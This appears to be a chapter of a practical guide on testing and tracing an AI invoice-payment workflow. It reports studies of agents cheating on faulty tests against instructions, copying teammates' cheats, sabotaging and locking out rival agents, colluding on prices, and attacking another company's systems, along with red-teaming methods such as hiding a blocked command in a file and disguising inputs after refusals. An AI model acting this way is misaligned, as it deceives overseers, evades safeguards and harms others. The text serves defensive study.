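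Instead of writing rules from scratch, a firm can start with a ready-made list. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts what skills can do into eight abilities and forbids ten combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Its program checks in less than a millisecond whether a new skill would complete a forbidden combination with those already installed. But a general list like this has no entry for a supplier's bank details, so a firm would have to add one.

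Another option is to work out the tools' abilities from their code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tool that fetches news and a tool that saves a user's preferences. The news tool stores its secret access key in memory that both tools share, and the preferences tool sends everything in that memory to an outside service. The key leaks only when the two tools are used together, and their descriptions don't mention the key.

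Their system, also called ACaM, reads the code without running it and follows secrets and outside text from one tool to the next. It uses a language model only for what it can't determine from the code's structure, such as whether a line checks someone's permission. When an answer depends on another tool, the system records a condition, such as "leaks a secret if the news tool has stored one". It then resolves these conditions repeatedly until nothing changes, much as Spera's method does.

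ACaM's average F1 score was 0.983 on 24 agents that the researchers had labelled by hand. Each agent took about one minute and cost about 77 cents. Language models working alone scored 0.814, even when the researchers picked the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. In a separate test on planted leaks, the models usually identified where a secret started and where it left, but they got the steps in between wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

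ACaM currently works only on Python code, and it can't analyse tools that run on someone else's server. That rules out the firm's records and payment tools, so the manager would have to describe those by hand.

It also assumes that once outside text reaches the model, any tool the model can call might receive it. In 43 public agents, it found about 1,900 risky paths, and 1,692 of them were ways for outside text to reach the model and act as instructions. Many agents are built to read outside text, so a long list of such paths isn't much help until the builder also considers what else the agent can do, such as paying people.

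### Possible is not the same as likely

A forbidden result in the closure might never occur. Wang and colleagues checked 1,520 public skills against their ten patterns and found 651 that matched none of them alone. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% matched a pattern. But the program recognised abilities partly from keywords, so it could treat a phrase like "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handles passwords and keys.

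The researchers then had a person review 200 of the matches. After weighting for how common each pattern was, they estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks and the rest were false alarms. This suggests that about 4% of all the pairs were risky. These estimates are rough because there was only one reviewer, who had already seen the verdicts of two language models.

Even when two skills together make a risky action possible, whether it happens depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models pairs of skills that made it possible to download a script and run it, then asked them to do so. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

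In another test, six models from other companies received the same request with different skills installed. They complied in 11 of 18 trials when they had a matching pair of skills and in 17 of 18 when they had none, so the skills did not cause them to comply. These models had no tools and could only describe what they would do, so their results are weaker evidence than the Claude trials.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, express the difference between possible and likely as a formula. The risk of a path is r = a × q, where a is the chance that the agent takes the path and q is the chance of harm once it does. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 leads the payments agent to request a change of bank details on a stranger's word, and one in five of those requests ends in a stolen payment. The risk is then one in 5,000 per invoice, so a firm with 400 invoices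 a month would lose about one payment a year.

The closure shows only whether the path exists, not the values of a and q. That is still worth knowing, because a and q can change without warning. A thief whose email fails can try again with different wording, and the provider may replace the model with one that is easier to persuade. In one test that Xie and colleagues designed to provoke harm, agents caused harm in 33.6% of trials with combined skills and almost never with the same skills in isolation.

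Dangerous combinations have also contributed to real incidents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that the risk came from a combination of factors rather than any single ability. These included command-line access, shared passwords or keys, and services the agents could reach over the network. A reviewer might have found each one acceptable on its own.

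### Finding combinations by testing

A builder can try to make the workflow go wrong instead of writing rules. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates this. The system builds on fuzzing, an established technique in which a program sends software many unusual inputs to find what breaks.

ChainFuzzer searches the tools' code for places where an input can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards from each place to find tools that could supply the input, either directly or through something like a saved file. A language model then discards chains of tools that no realistic task would involve. In 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools, this left 2,388 chains to try.

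The next problem is getting the agent to follow a chain, since the agent chooses its own calls. ChainFuzzer writes a request, runs the agent, compares the calls it made with the intended ones, and repairs the request. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. On a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs before the repairs and 95% after.

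Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful input, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, and checks whether it takes effect. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer disguises the input and tries again. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 separate problems in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them required more than one tool. The search took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and about 121 million tokens. These results show what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often the applications fail in normal use.

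*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines analysis and testing on a larger scale. For each pair of tools on an MCP server, its system asks a language model whether one tool could supply something the other uses. The system then builds chains of up to four tools and proposes an attack for each. It reported 8,422 chains across 10,121 servers. The researchers tested the 20 chains reported in a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 19. They could not produce the same effect with the last tool alone in any of the 19.

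In one of their examples, a tester can find a problem that a closure would miss. A server has a tool that runs commands but refuses any that contain dangerous words, such as the command for deleting files. Another tool on the server writes files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file and then ask the first tool to run the file. A builder who had recorded the first tool's ability as "runs harmless commands" would have computed a closure that wrongly looked safe. Ordinary code analysis would miss the problem too, because neither tool's code calls the other. The tools are connected only when a model or a person uses one after the other.

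Testing also produces a working example, which is harder to dismiss than a theoretical path. When Wu and colleagues report a problem, a developer can reproduce it by running the same request.

Yet neither system would have found the theft in the invoice workflow. ChainFuzzer looks for five kinds of technical fault, and a payment to the wrong account isn't one of them, since the payment tool would be working as designed. Zha and colleagues' system examines one server at a time, while the firm's mail connector and accounting tools come from different providers. A builder could extend either system, but would first have to specify the same forbidden result that the closure needs, which is an outsider receiving the firm's money.

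Finding nothing forbidden in a test is also weaker evidence than finding nothing forbidden in the closure. The tester may not have tried the right input, or the model may have refused a request that it would accept in another run. If the abilities and rules are complete, a result outside the closure can't happen in any run. But few builders can be sure that their rules are complete, so it makes sense to use both methods.

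The manager can start with the closure and test the paths it reveals. To test the split workflow, the manager sends 20 fake announcements of new bank accounts to a copy of it, with a test set of vendor records and a stand-in for the payment tool. If the vendor agent changes even one account, the danger is real and the manager has an example to show the accounting provider. If it changes none, the true success rate for similar emails could still be as high as 16%, according to the Wilson interval from the prediction test, and a thief needs only one success. Either way, the split would add an agent without removing the danger, so the manager keeps the single records agent and looks for a way to remove its control over bank details.

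## Measuring how the workflow behaves over many runs

A closure shows the office manager what the workflow could do, but not how often it will do each thing. To find out how often it pays the right amount to the right supplier, the manager has to run it many times and count the correct payments. One good run is weak evidence because the agent may handle the same invoice differently next time.

### Same input, different paths

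*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or finding a free slot in a calendar, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model.

Yagubyan compared the order of the tool calls in each pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − d / L

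Here d is the smallest number of calls you would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and L is the length of the longer sequence. Suppose the records agent opens a message, fetches the attachment, looks up the vendor and pays. In a second run it does the same but also consults the research subagent before paying. Then d is 1 and L is 5, so the similarity is 0.8. The average similarity in the study was 0.87. The arguments the models wrote varied more, with an average agreement of 0.69 on a similar scale, and the final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

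Some of this variation is harmless. The half of the models that used more consistent sequences of tools got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the other half, but the consistency of the arguments they gave those tools had no clear connection with success. For example, a contact search for "alice" finds the same person as one for "Alice". The manager shouldn't rely on this, though, because a different invoice number in a payment request is a serious mistake, and because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

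Vague requests made the arguments much less consistent, and differences between the models had a smaller effect. A manager who wants more consistent behaviour should probably rewrite unclear instructions before trying another model.

A language model's results can vary between runs even when its randomness is turned down. Models normally pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with temperature set to zero wherever a model allowed this. The models still often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another. This may be because providers process many requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences that vary with how busy the servers are. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and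 sometimes less, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

Tools add variation of their own. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool results can lead an agent to take different steps even when the model chooses its words without any randomness. For example, if a search engine changes the order of two companies with similar names between runs, the research subagent might report on the wrong one.

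### How far a good result can be trusted

Suppose a run takes twelve steps, and each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve succeed is 0.98¹², or about 78%. The chance that five runs in a row succeed is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. For 95% of runs to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

Now suppose the manager tests 100 invoices and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a workflow with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure:

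(1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Dividing 3 by the number of flawless runs gives a quick approximation. The Wilson interval from the prediction test gives 3.7% because it also allows for error in the other direction. With 400 invoices a month, a 3% failure rate would mean about 12 mistakes a month. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the manager would need about 3,000 flawless runs.

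Three recent tests measured how often agents succeed on every attempt at a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times through each of 100 simulated workdays, with another model playing their colleagues. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used ten variations of each type of task, with different records and values, instead of repeating one input.

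| Model and test | Attempts | Average success | All succeed | All would succeed if every case were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Astra 6.2, Barres and colleagues | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, *Terminal Agents* | 10 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 9.1% |

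The figures in the last column, calculated by simple multiplication, are far too low because failures cluster on certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs, so its failures must have come from the rest. Qwen3.8-27B was more erratic. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on more than three quarters of all tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

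Clustering also affects how the manager should spend a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty of a measured success rate into two parts:

variance = (τ² + v/N) / M

M is the number of different cases and N the number of runs per case. τ² measures how much the success rate differs from case to case, and v is the average variation between runs of the same case. Running each case more times shrinks only the contribution from v.

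Suppose a workflow succeeds 99% of the time on nine in ten invoices and 40% of the time on the rest. If the manager runs 20 invoices ten times each, the standard error of the overall success rate is 4.2 percentage points. Running 200 different invoices once each takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Even a thousand runs of each of the original 20 invoices would leave it at about 4 points. The manager still needs repeated runs to see whether the workflow handles a given invoice the same way every time.

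### When errors aren't independent

The 78% figure for twelve steps can be too low, since later steps may catch earlier mistakes. If the agent misreads 2% of amounts but notices nine in ten of these errors when it compares the invoice with the order, only 0.2% of amounts remain wrong. With a check that good after each of the twelve steps, about 98% of runs would succeed.

The same arithmetic can also overstate how much a check helps. Suppose the manager adds a second agent that reads each amount again. If each agent misreads 2% of amounts, independently of the other, both will be wrong on only one invoice in 2,500. But if they use the same model and it misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, the second agent will probably repeat the mistake, and the rate will stay close to one in 50.

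Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A different model may therefore be better at checking an agent's work, and ordinary code that compares two numbers is better still.

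### A test plan for the invoices

The manager can now plan a larger test than the 20 invoices used so far.

| Group | Cases | Runs per case | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 100 | Last quarter's invoices |
| Ordinary, repeated | 10 | 10 | 100 | The same invoice, with the covering email reworded in half the runs |
| Rare | 15 | 20 | 300 | A new bank account, a reminder for a paid invoice, two part deliveries on one bill |
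| Broken | 10 | 10 | 100 | A missing page, an unreadable amount, a payment request that times out |

The plan should include reworded tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models do worse when someone merely rephrases the task. They also deliberately made a fifth of the tool operations fail, and most models coped well. In Li and colleagues' test, however, an average of about 80% of the failures involved agents that didn't recover from tool errors, unmet conditions or lookups that found nothing. Sometimes the agents carried on as if the step had worked. Retrying may be enough after a brief outage, but it won't find a vendor whose name the agent has misspelt, so the broken cases should include both kinds of failure. A timeout on the payment tool is especially useful to test, because an agent that retries may pay twice.

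Every run has to start from the same copy of the mailbox, orders and vendor records, with a stand-in for the payment tool. Otherwise a payment recorded in one run could change what the agent does in the next. The manager can also save the web pages that the research subagent reads and reuse them in some runs. If the results vary less with saved pages than with live ones, the web is contributing to the inconsistency.

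As in the regression runs, the manager should check the records rather than rely on the agent's own report. Li and colleagues check for effects that are wrong, missing or extra. For an invoice, the records must show the right payment, no second payment, and no change to the vendor's bank details.

Some mistakes matter even though they don't show in the final result. On one of the simulated workdays, Astra 6.2 had to update a television schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show, and keep its colleagues informed. In two of three runs, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it. An agent that changes a supplier's account details, makes a payment and then restores the old details would also leave final records that look correct.

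The manager therefore needs to check the agent's steps as well, confirming that it looked up the vendor before paying, found a matching order, and never called the tool for editing bank details. These checks shouldn't require one exact sequence, because several sequences can be correct. They also shouldn't depend on the wording of the agent's messages, which varies even when its actions stay the same.

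Language models that grade runs need specific checks for each task. Without them, four of the five models that Barres and colleagues tested as graders missed more than half of the failures. Checks on what an agent must not do are particularly important, because giving models more time to reason reduced their failures to act by 30% but their failures to refrain from acting by only 10%.

The manager should decide in advance what counts as passing and avoid averaging everything into one score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. Twenty flawless runs on the fake announcements of new bank accounts would prove little. It would take about 300 to be reasonably confident that the workflow fails on such an email no more than 1% of the time, and a thief could still write an email unlike any of those tested. For a mistake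 this expensive, it is better to make the action impossible than to keep testing.

More runs also can't correct a poor choice of cases, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. If last quarter's invoices contain no annual insurance bill, the manager will learn nothing about how the workflow handles one.

### What groups of agents do

Agents can behave differently together than alone. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that their interactions can create new kinds of failure. Anthropic's experiments give several examples.

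In one experiment, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. With 80 agents, groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted because they often conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them the chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

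Agents also had trouble sharing what they knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favored the wrong candidate, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups using other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so each model could make the decision, but most groups failed to combine the evidence.

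In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Testing one seller alone couldn't have revealed this, because collusion requires at least two.

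The most serious conflict arose from contradictory instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own software. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

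Groups of agents can also do well. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share their findings on a forum. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. Half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents in the group could help each other, but none depended on another's work.

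### How cheating spread from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

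Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label on a cheat made a large difference, but agents still copied rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents probably copy cheats both because they treat acceptance as permission and because they find passing code in the record that they couldn't get honestly.

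Warnings worked much better when the cheat was not labelled "accepted". When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". The habit could also carry over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes was much less affected.

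Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task.

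The spread of cheating also depends on the model. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so they show more about how cheating can spread than about how often it starts.

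The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind. The agents were writing mathematical proofs, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on cybersecurity tasks that each agent was supposed to attempt separately. Roughly 1,200 of the agents found an unintended way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and many then attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents adopted goals from one another, although some refused to take part. Tests of isolated agents couldn't have shown how these agents would influence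 each other.

### How close these groups are to a business workflow

The office manager's two agents have little in common with the 1,200 agents that attacked a computer system. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public product. It is also unclear how much the agents corrupted each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

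Anthropic's groups mostly consisted of equals with no clear chain of command. The research subagent only receives a request and returns a report. Anthropic says agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools in this way. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and often different models.

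A firm that controls all its agents can prevent some of these problems by giving them compatible instructions. It has less control when it deals with other firms' agents, which is the situation *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses. If Harlow Paper started using an agent to send invoices and chase payments, the manager could no longer test the whole arrangement alone.

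Good laboratory results don't guarantee that a workflow will behave well in deployment either. *Agents of Chaos* argues that existing safety tests are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. The manager should therefore check the workflow for the conditions that caused trouble in the experiments, even if the setting is different.

The records agent in a small firm has instructions to pay every invoice on time, but a colleague might set up another agent to delay payments when cash is short. Each could pass its own tests, so the manager should run them together on a copy of the accounts before letting them share the real ones. The Gradient Institute recommends this kind of staged testing, starting with simulations and moving gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm.

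The invoice workflow also includes a decision like the one about whom to hire. The manager can give the research subagent a saved web page showing that a supplier has gone out of business, while the email looks normal. If the subagent leaves this out of its report, or the records agent pays despite reading it, testing either agent alone might not reveal the problem.

Vaid's faulty test is perhaps the closest match. Suppose the accounting software accepts a payment only with an order number, but a few genuine invoices have none. An honest agent would hold such an invoice and explain why, but a cheating agent could enter an old order's number to get the payment accepted. If the manager also lets the agent read a log of past payments so that it treats similar invoices alike, the agent could follow that example on later invoices.

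The manager can test this with 40 runs on an invoice without an order number. In 20 of them the log is clean, and in the other 20 it includes a payment that went through with a borrowed number. Suppose the agent borrows a number in none of the runs with a clean log and in six of the runs with the payment in the log. If the log made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance of all six falling in the group with the payment. The manager should then keep unchecked payments out of the log and tell the agent that it may hold an invoice when it can't find an order.

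## Recording runs and finding the step that went wrong

Suppose a French supplier, Papeterie Morel, complains that the firm underpaid it by £122.14. The office manager can use test runs to estimate how often the workflow makes such mistakes, but not to find out why it made this one. The manager needs a trace for that, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. Recording has to be on before the mistake happens, because the agent may make different choices if the manager runs the same invoice again.

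### What a trace has to hold

Someone who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct the run from its trace. For the invoice workflow, this takes:

- the invoice, the order and the vendor's entry as they stood at the start
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the instructions, skills and tool list, or hashes that identify saved copies of them
- the full text the model received at each call, and its reply
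- every tool call, with its time, arguments, result and any error
- which agent made each call, and at whose request
- any approval that a person gave

Many logs keep only what the agents wrote and leave out the text the model received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission on 220 failed runs of three agent systems, all recorded in full. A program built on a language model tried to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. It got the agent right in 66% of cases and the step in 30% when given the full traces, compared with 54% and 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

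In the Morel run, for example, the outputs show that the research subagent reported an exchange rate of 1.31, and the inputs show whether the subagent was given the word "euro".

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies for *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and warn that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. Their checklist includes the permission behind each action. Without a record of that permission, the manager might see that an agent changed a supplier's bank details but not whether anyone had allowed it to.

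### Nested spans

Tracing software usually stores a run as spans. A span covers one operation, such as a tool call, and records when it started and ended and which larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for the spans of AI agents. Simplified, the Morel run would look like this:

- Run workflow: pay invoice
  - Call agent: records agent
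    - Call model
    - Execute tool: fetch attachment
    - Call agent: research subagent
      - Call model
      - Execute tool: open web page
    - Execute tool: pay

The indentation shows what called what. A flat log would list the same events chronologically, which gets confusing when several agents work at once and their entries alternate.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* was still marked "Development" in April 2026, and the conventions have changed often. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows and split agent calls into two kinds, "client" and "internal". In OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls, "client" means the model runs in a separate process, usually on another machine, and "internal" means it runs inside the same program.

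The difference matters when the called agent belongs to someone else. Suppose the manager replaces the research subagent with a research service from another company. The firm's trace would contain a single client span with the request, the answer "1.31" and how long the call took. Any records of the service's model calls, the pages it opened and the subagents it used would stay on the other company's computers. That company could share its spans, but it may not want to reveal how its service works. The manager can at least require each answer to include the web address, the currency and the time of the rate.

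The conventions identify which agent and version ran, but TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that they also omit who authorised the agent to act and under what constraints. An auditor will need that information, though a programmer looking for a fault may not.

### Which step to blame

Suppose the trace shows the following six steps. A pound was worth 1.15 euros that day, so the firm should have paid £1,000.

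| Step | What happened | What would have been better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The records agent opens the invoice, which is for 1,150 euros | – |
| 2 | It asks the research subagent for "today's exchange rate for the pound" | Naming the euro |
| 3 | The research subagent finds the US dollar rate and reports "1.31" | Asking which currency, or reporting "1.31 US dollars" |
| 4 | The records agent divides 1,150 by 1.31 and gets £877.86 | Checking which currency the rate is for |
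| 5 | It compares this with the order for £1,000 and assumes that the supplier gave a discount | Holding the invoice |
| 6 | It pays £877.86 | Asking the manager first |

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Under the usual definition, the cause is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) state it formally in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. For each step i, imagine that someone corrects it and lets the run continue from there. Let Δᵢ be 1 if the corrected run succeeds and 0 if it still fails. The decisive step is then

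i* = min { i : Δᵢ = 1 }

and the agent that took this step is the responsible one. If holding the invoice counts as a success, then correcting any step from 2 to 6 would have been enough. Step 2 is the earliest, so the definition blames the records agent.

Reasonable people could still disagree. Some might blame the subagent for step 3, because a competent researcher would have asked which currency the records agent meant. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later step is meant to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that step. Comparing the amount with the order is such a check, so they would probably choose step 5.

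The usual definition also doesn't specify what counts as a correction. At step 1 the agent could have passed all foreign invoices to the manager, which would have prevented the mistake too. If every possible improvement counted, the first step would be to blame for almost any failure, so annotators must judge which steps were mistakes before they can apply the formula.

Chance also makes it harder to identify the step that went wrong, because the model's output may differ each time the run continues. A correction might lead to success in eight runs out of ten, and the uncorrected run might succeed on a second try.

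Experts agree only moderately well on which agent and which step went wrong. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a typical dispute. An orchestrator noted that a place must be within a five-minute walk, but the agent searching the web ignored this. It isn't clear whether the orchestrator should have repeated the condition or the searching agent should have remembered it.

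### How often programs find the step

Who&When, an influential benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these runs, 126 are short, averaging about nine steps, and 58 are longer, with up to 130 steps.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues published MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the results. Under MAST, step 3 of the Morel run would be a failure to ask for clarification and step 5 an incorrect verification. Knowing the type of failure helps the manager choose a remedy, while Who&When is about finding where the failure happened. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems in the MAST study failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, though they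 used models that are now old.

Early attempts to automate attribution did badly at finding the step that went wrong. Both the programs and the models have since improved. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to name the step. The next table compares their results with those of EMFA, Liao and colleagues' program, which uses the older model GPT-4o.

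| Method | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Older model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

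Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 long and 63 short runs, too few to show which method is best. Still, the table suggests that a recent model given a simple request does about as well as an elaborate program built on an old model. Even the best methods found the right step in only about two in five long runs and half of the short ones. Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible, given how often experts disagree.

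In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that programs tend to wrongly attribute failures to the agents that search the web or verify results, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In one system that Chen and colleagues studied, their program found the decisive step in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. Most of that system's failures began early. A program that reads the Morel trace might similarly attribute the failure to the payment, where the wrong amount is easiest to see.

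The manager can still use an imperfect answer as a place to start reading. If the program names step 4, the manager can find the vague request by reading back only two steps.

### Reading, mapping or rerunning

The simplest way to find the step that went wrong is to give a model the whole log. The model can also read the log one step at a time, or repeatedly decide which half contains the mistake. On Chen and colleagues' full traces, reading the whole log at once found the right step in 28% of cases, going step by step in 17%, and halving in 13%.

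A causal graph shows which steps used which information. CHIEF, the system that Wang, Wu and colleagues built, first divides a run into subtasks and records each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results. It then links each result to the later steps that used it, and has a model describe what each subtask should have achieved. CHIEF then works backwards to find subtasks that fell short. It rules out mistakes that a later step corrected and steps that only passed on another agent's mistake.

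For the Morel run, the graph would lead from the payment to the calculation, then to the figure 1.31, and then to the vague request. It would leave out any unrelated searches. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. Without this check, its accuracy at finding the faulty step in short runs fell from 50% to 33%.

Both systems use a model to predict whether a correction would have helped, which a rerun can test. *DoVer* (2025) presents a system that proposes an explanation for a failure, changes the suspected step and runs the agents again from there. This requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's full state at that step, and adding checkpoints to existing agent software took considerable engineering work. An agent on another company's computers usually can't be returned to an earlier state.

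Reruns also use many more tokens, as Wang, Wu and colleagues show in a comparison of three methods that all had access to the task's correct answer. One method, FAMAS, repeats a failed task many times and looks for steps that occur mostly in failures.

| Method | Tokens per long run | Tokens per short run | Right step, long runs | Right step, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log | 21,581 | 5,833 | 5.2% | 13.5% |
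| Causal graph (CHIEF) | 55,085 | 19,504 | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| Many reruns (FAMAS) | 431,620 | 116,660 | 41.4% | 23.8% |

FAMAS repeats whole tasks, while DoVer tests one suspected step, so their costs may be quite different. Chen and colleagues tried the more targeted approach and found that reruns raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step only from 30% to 33%.

At the other extreme, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model that scores all the steps in a run in 0.61 seconds. But training it requires failed runs with the mistakes marked, and a small firm won't have many of those.

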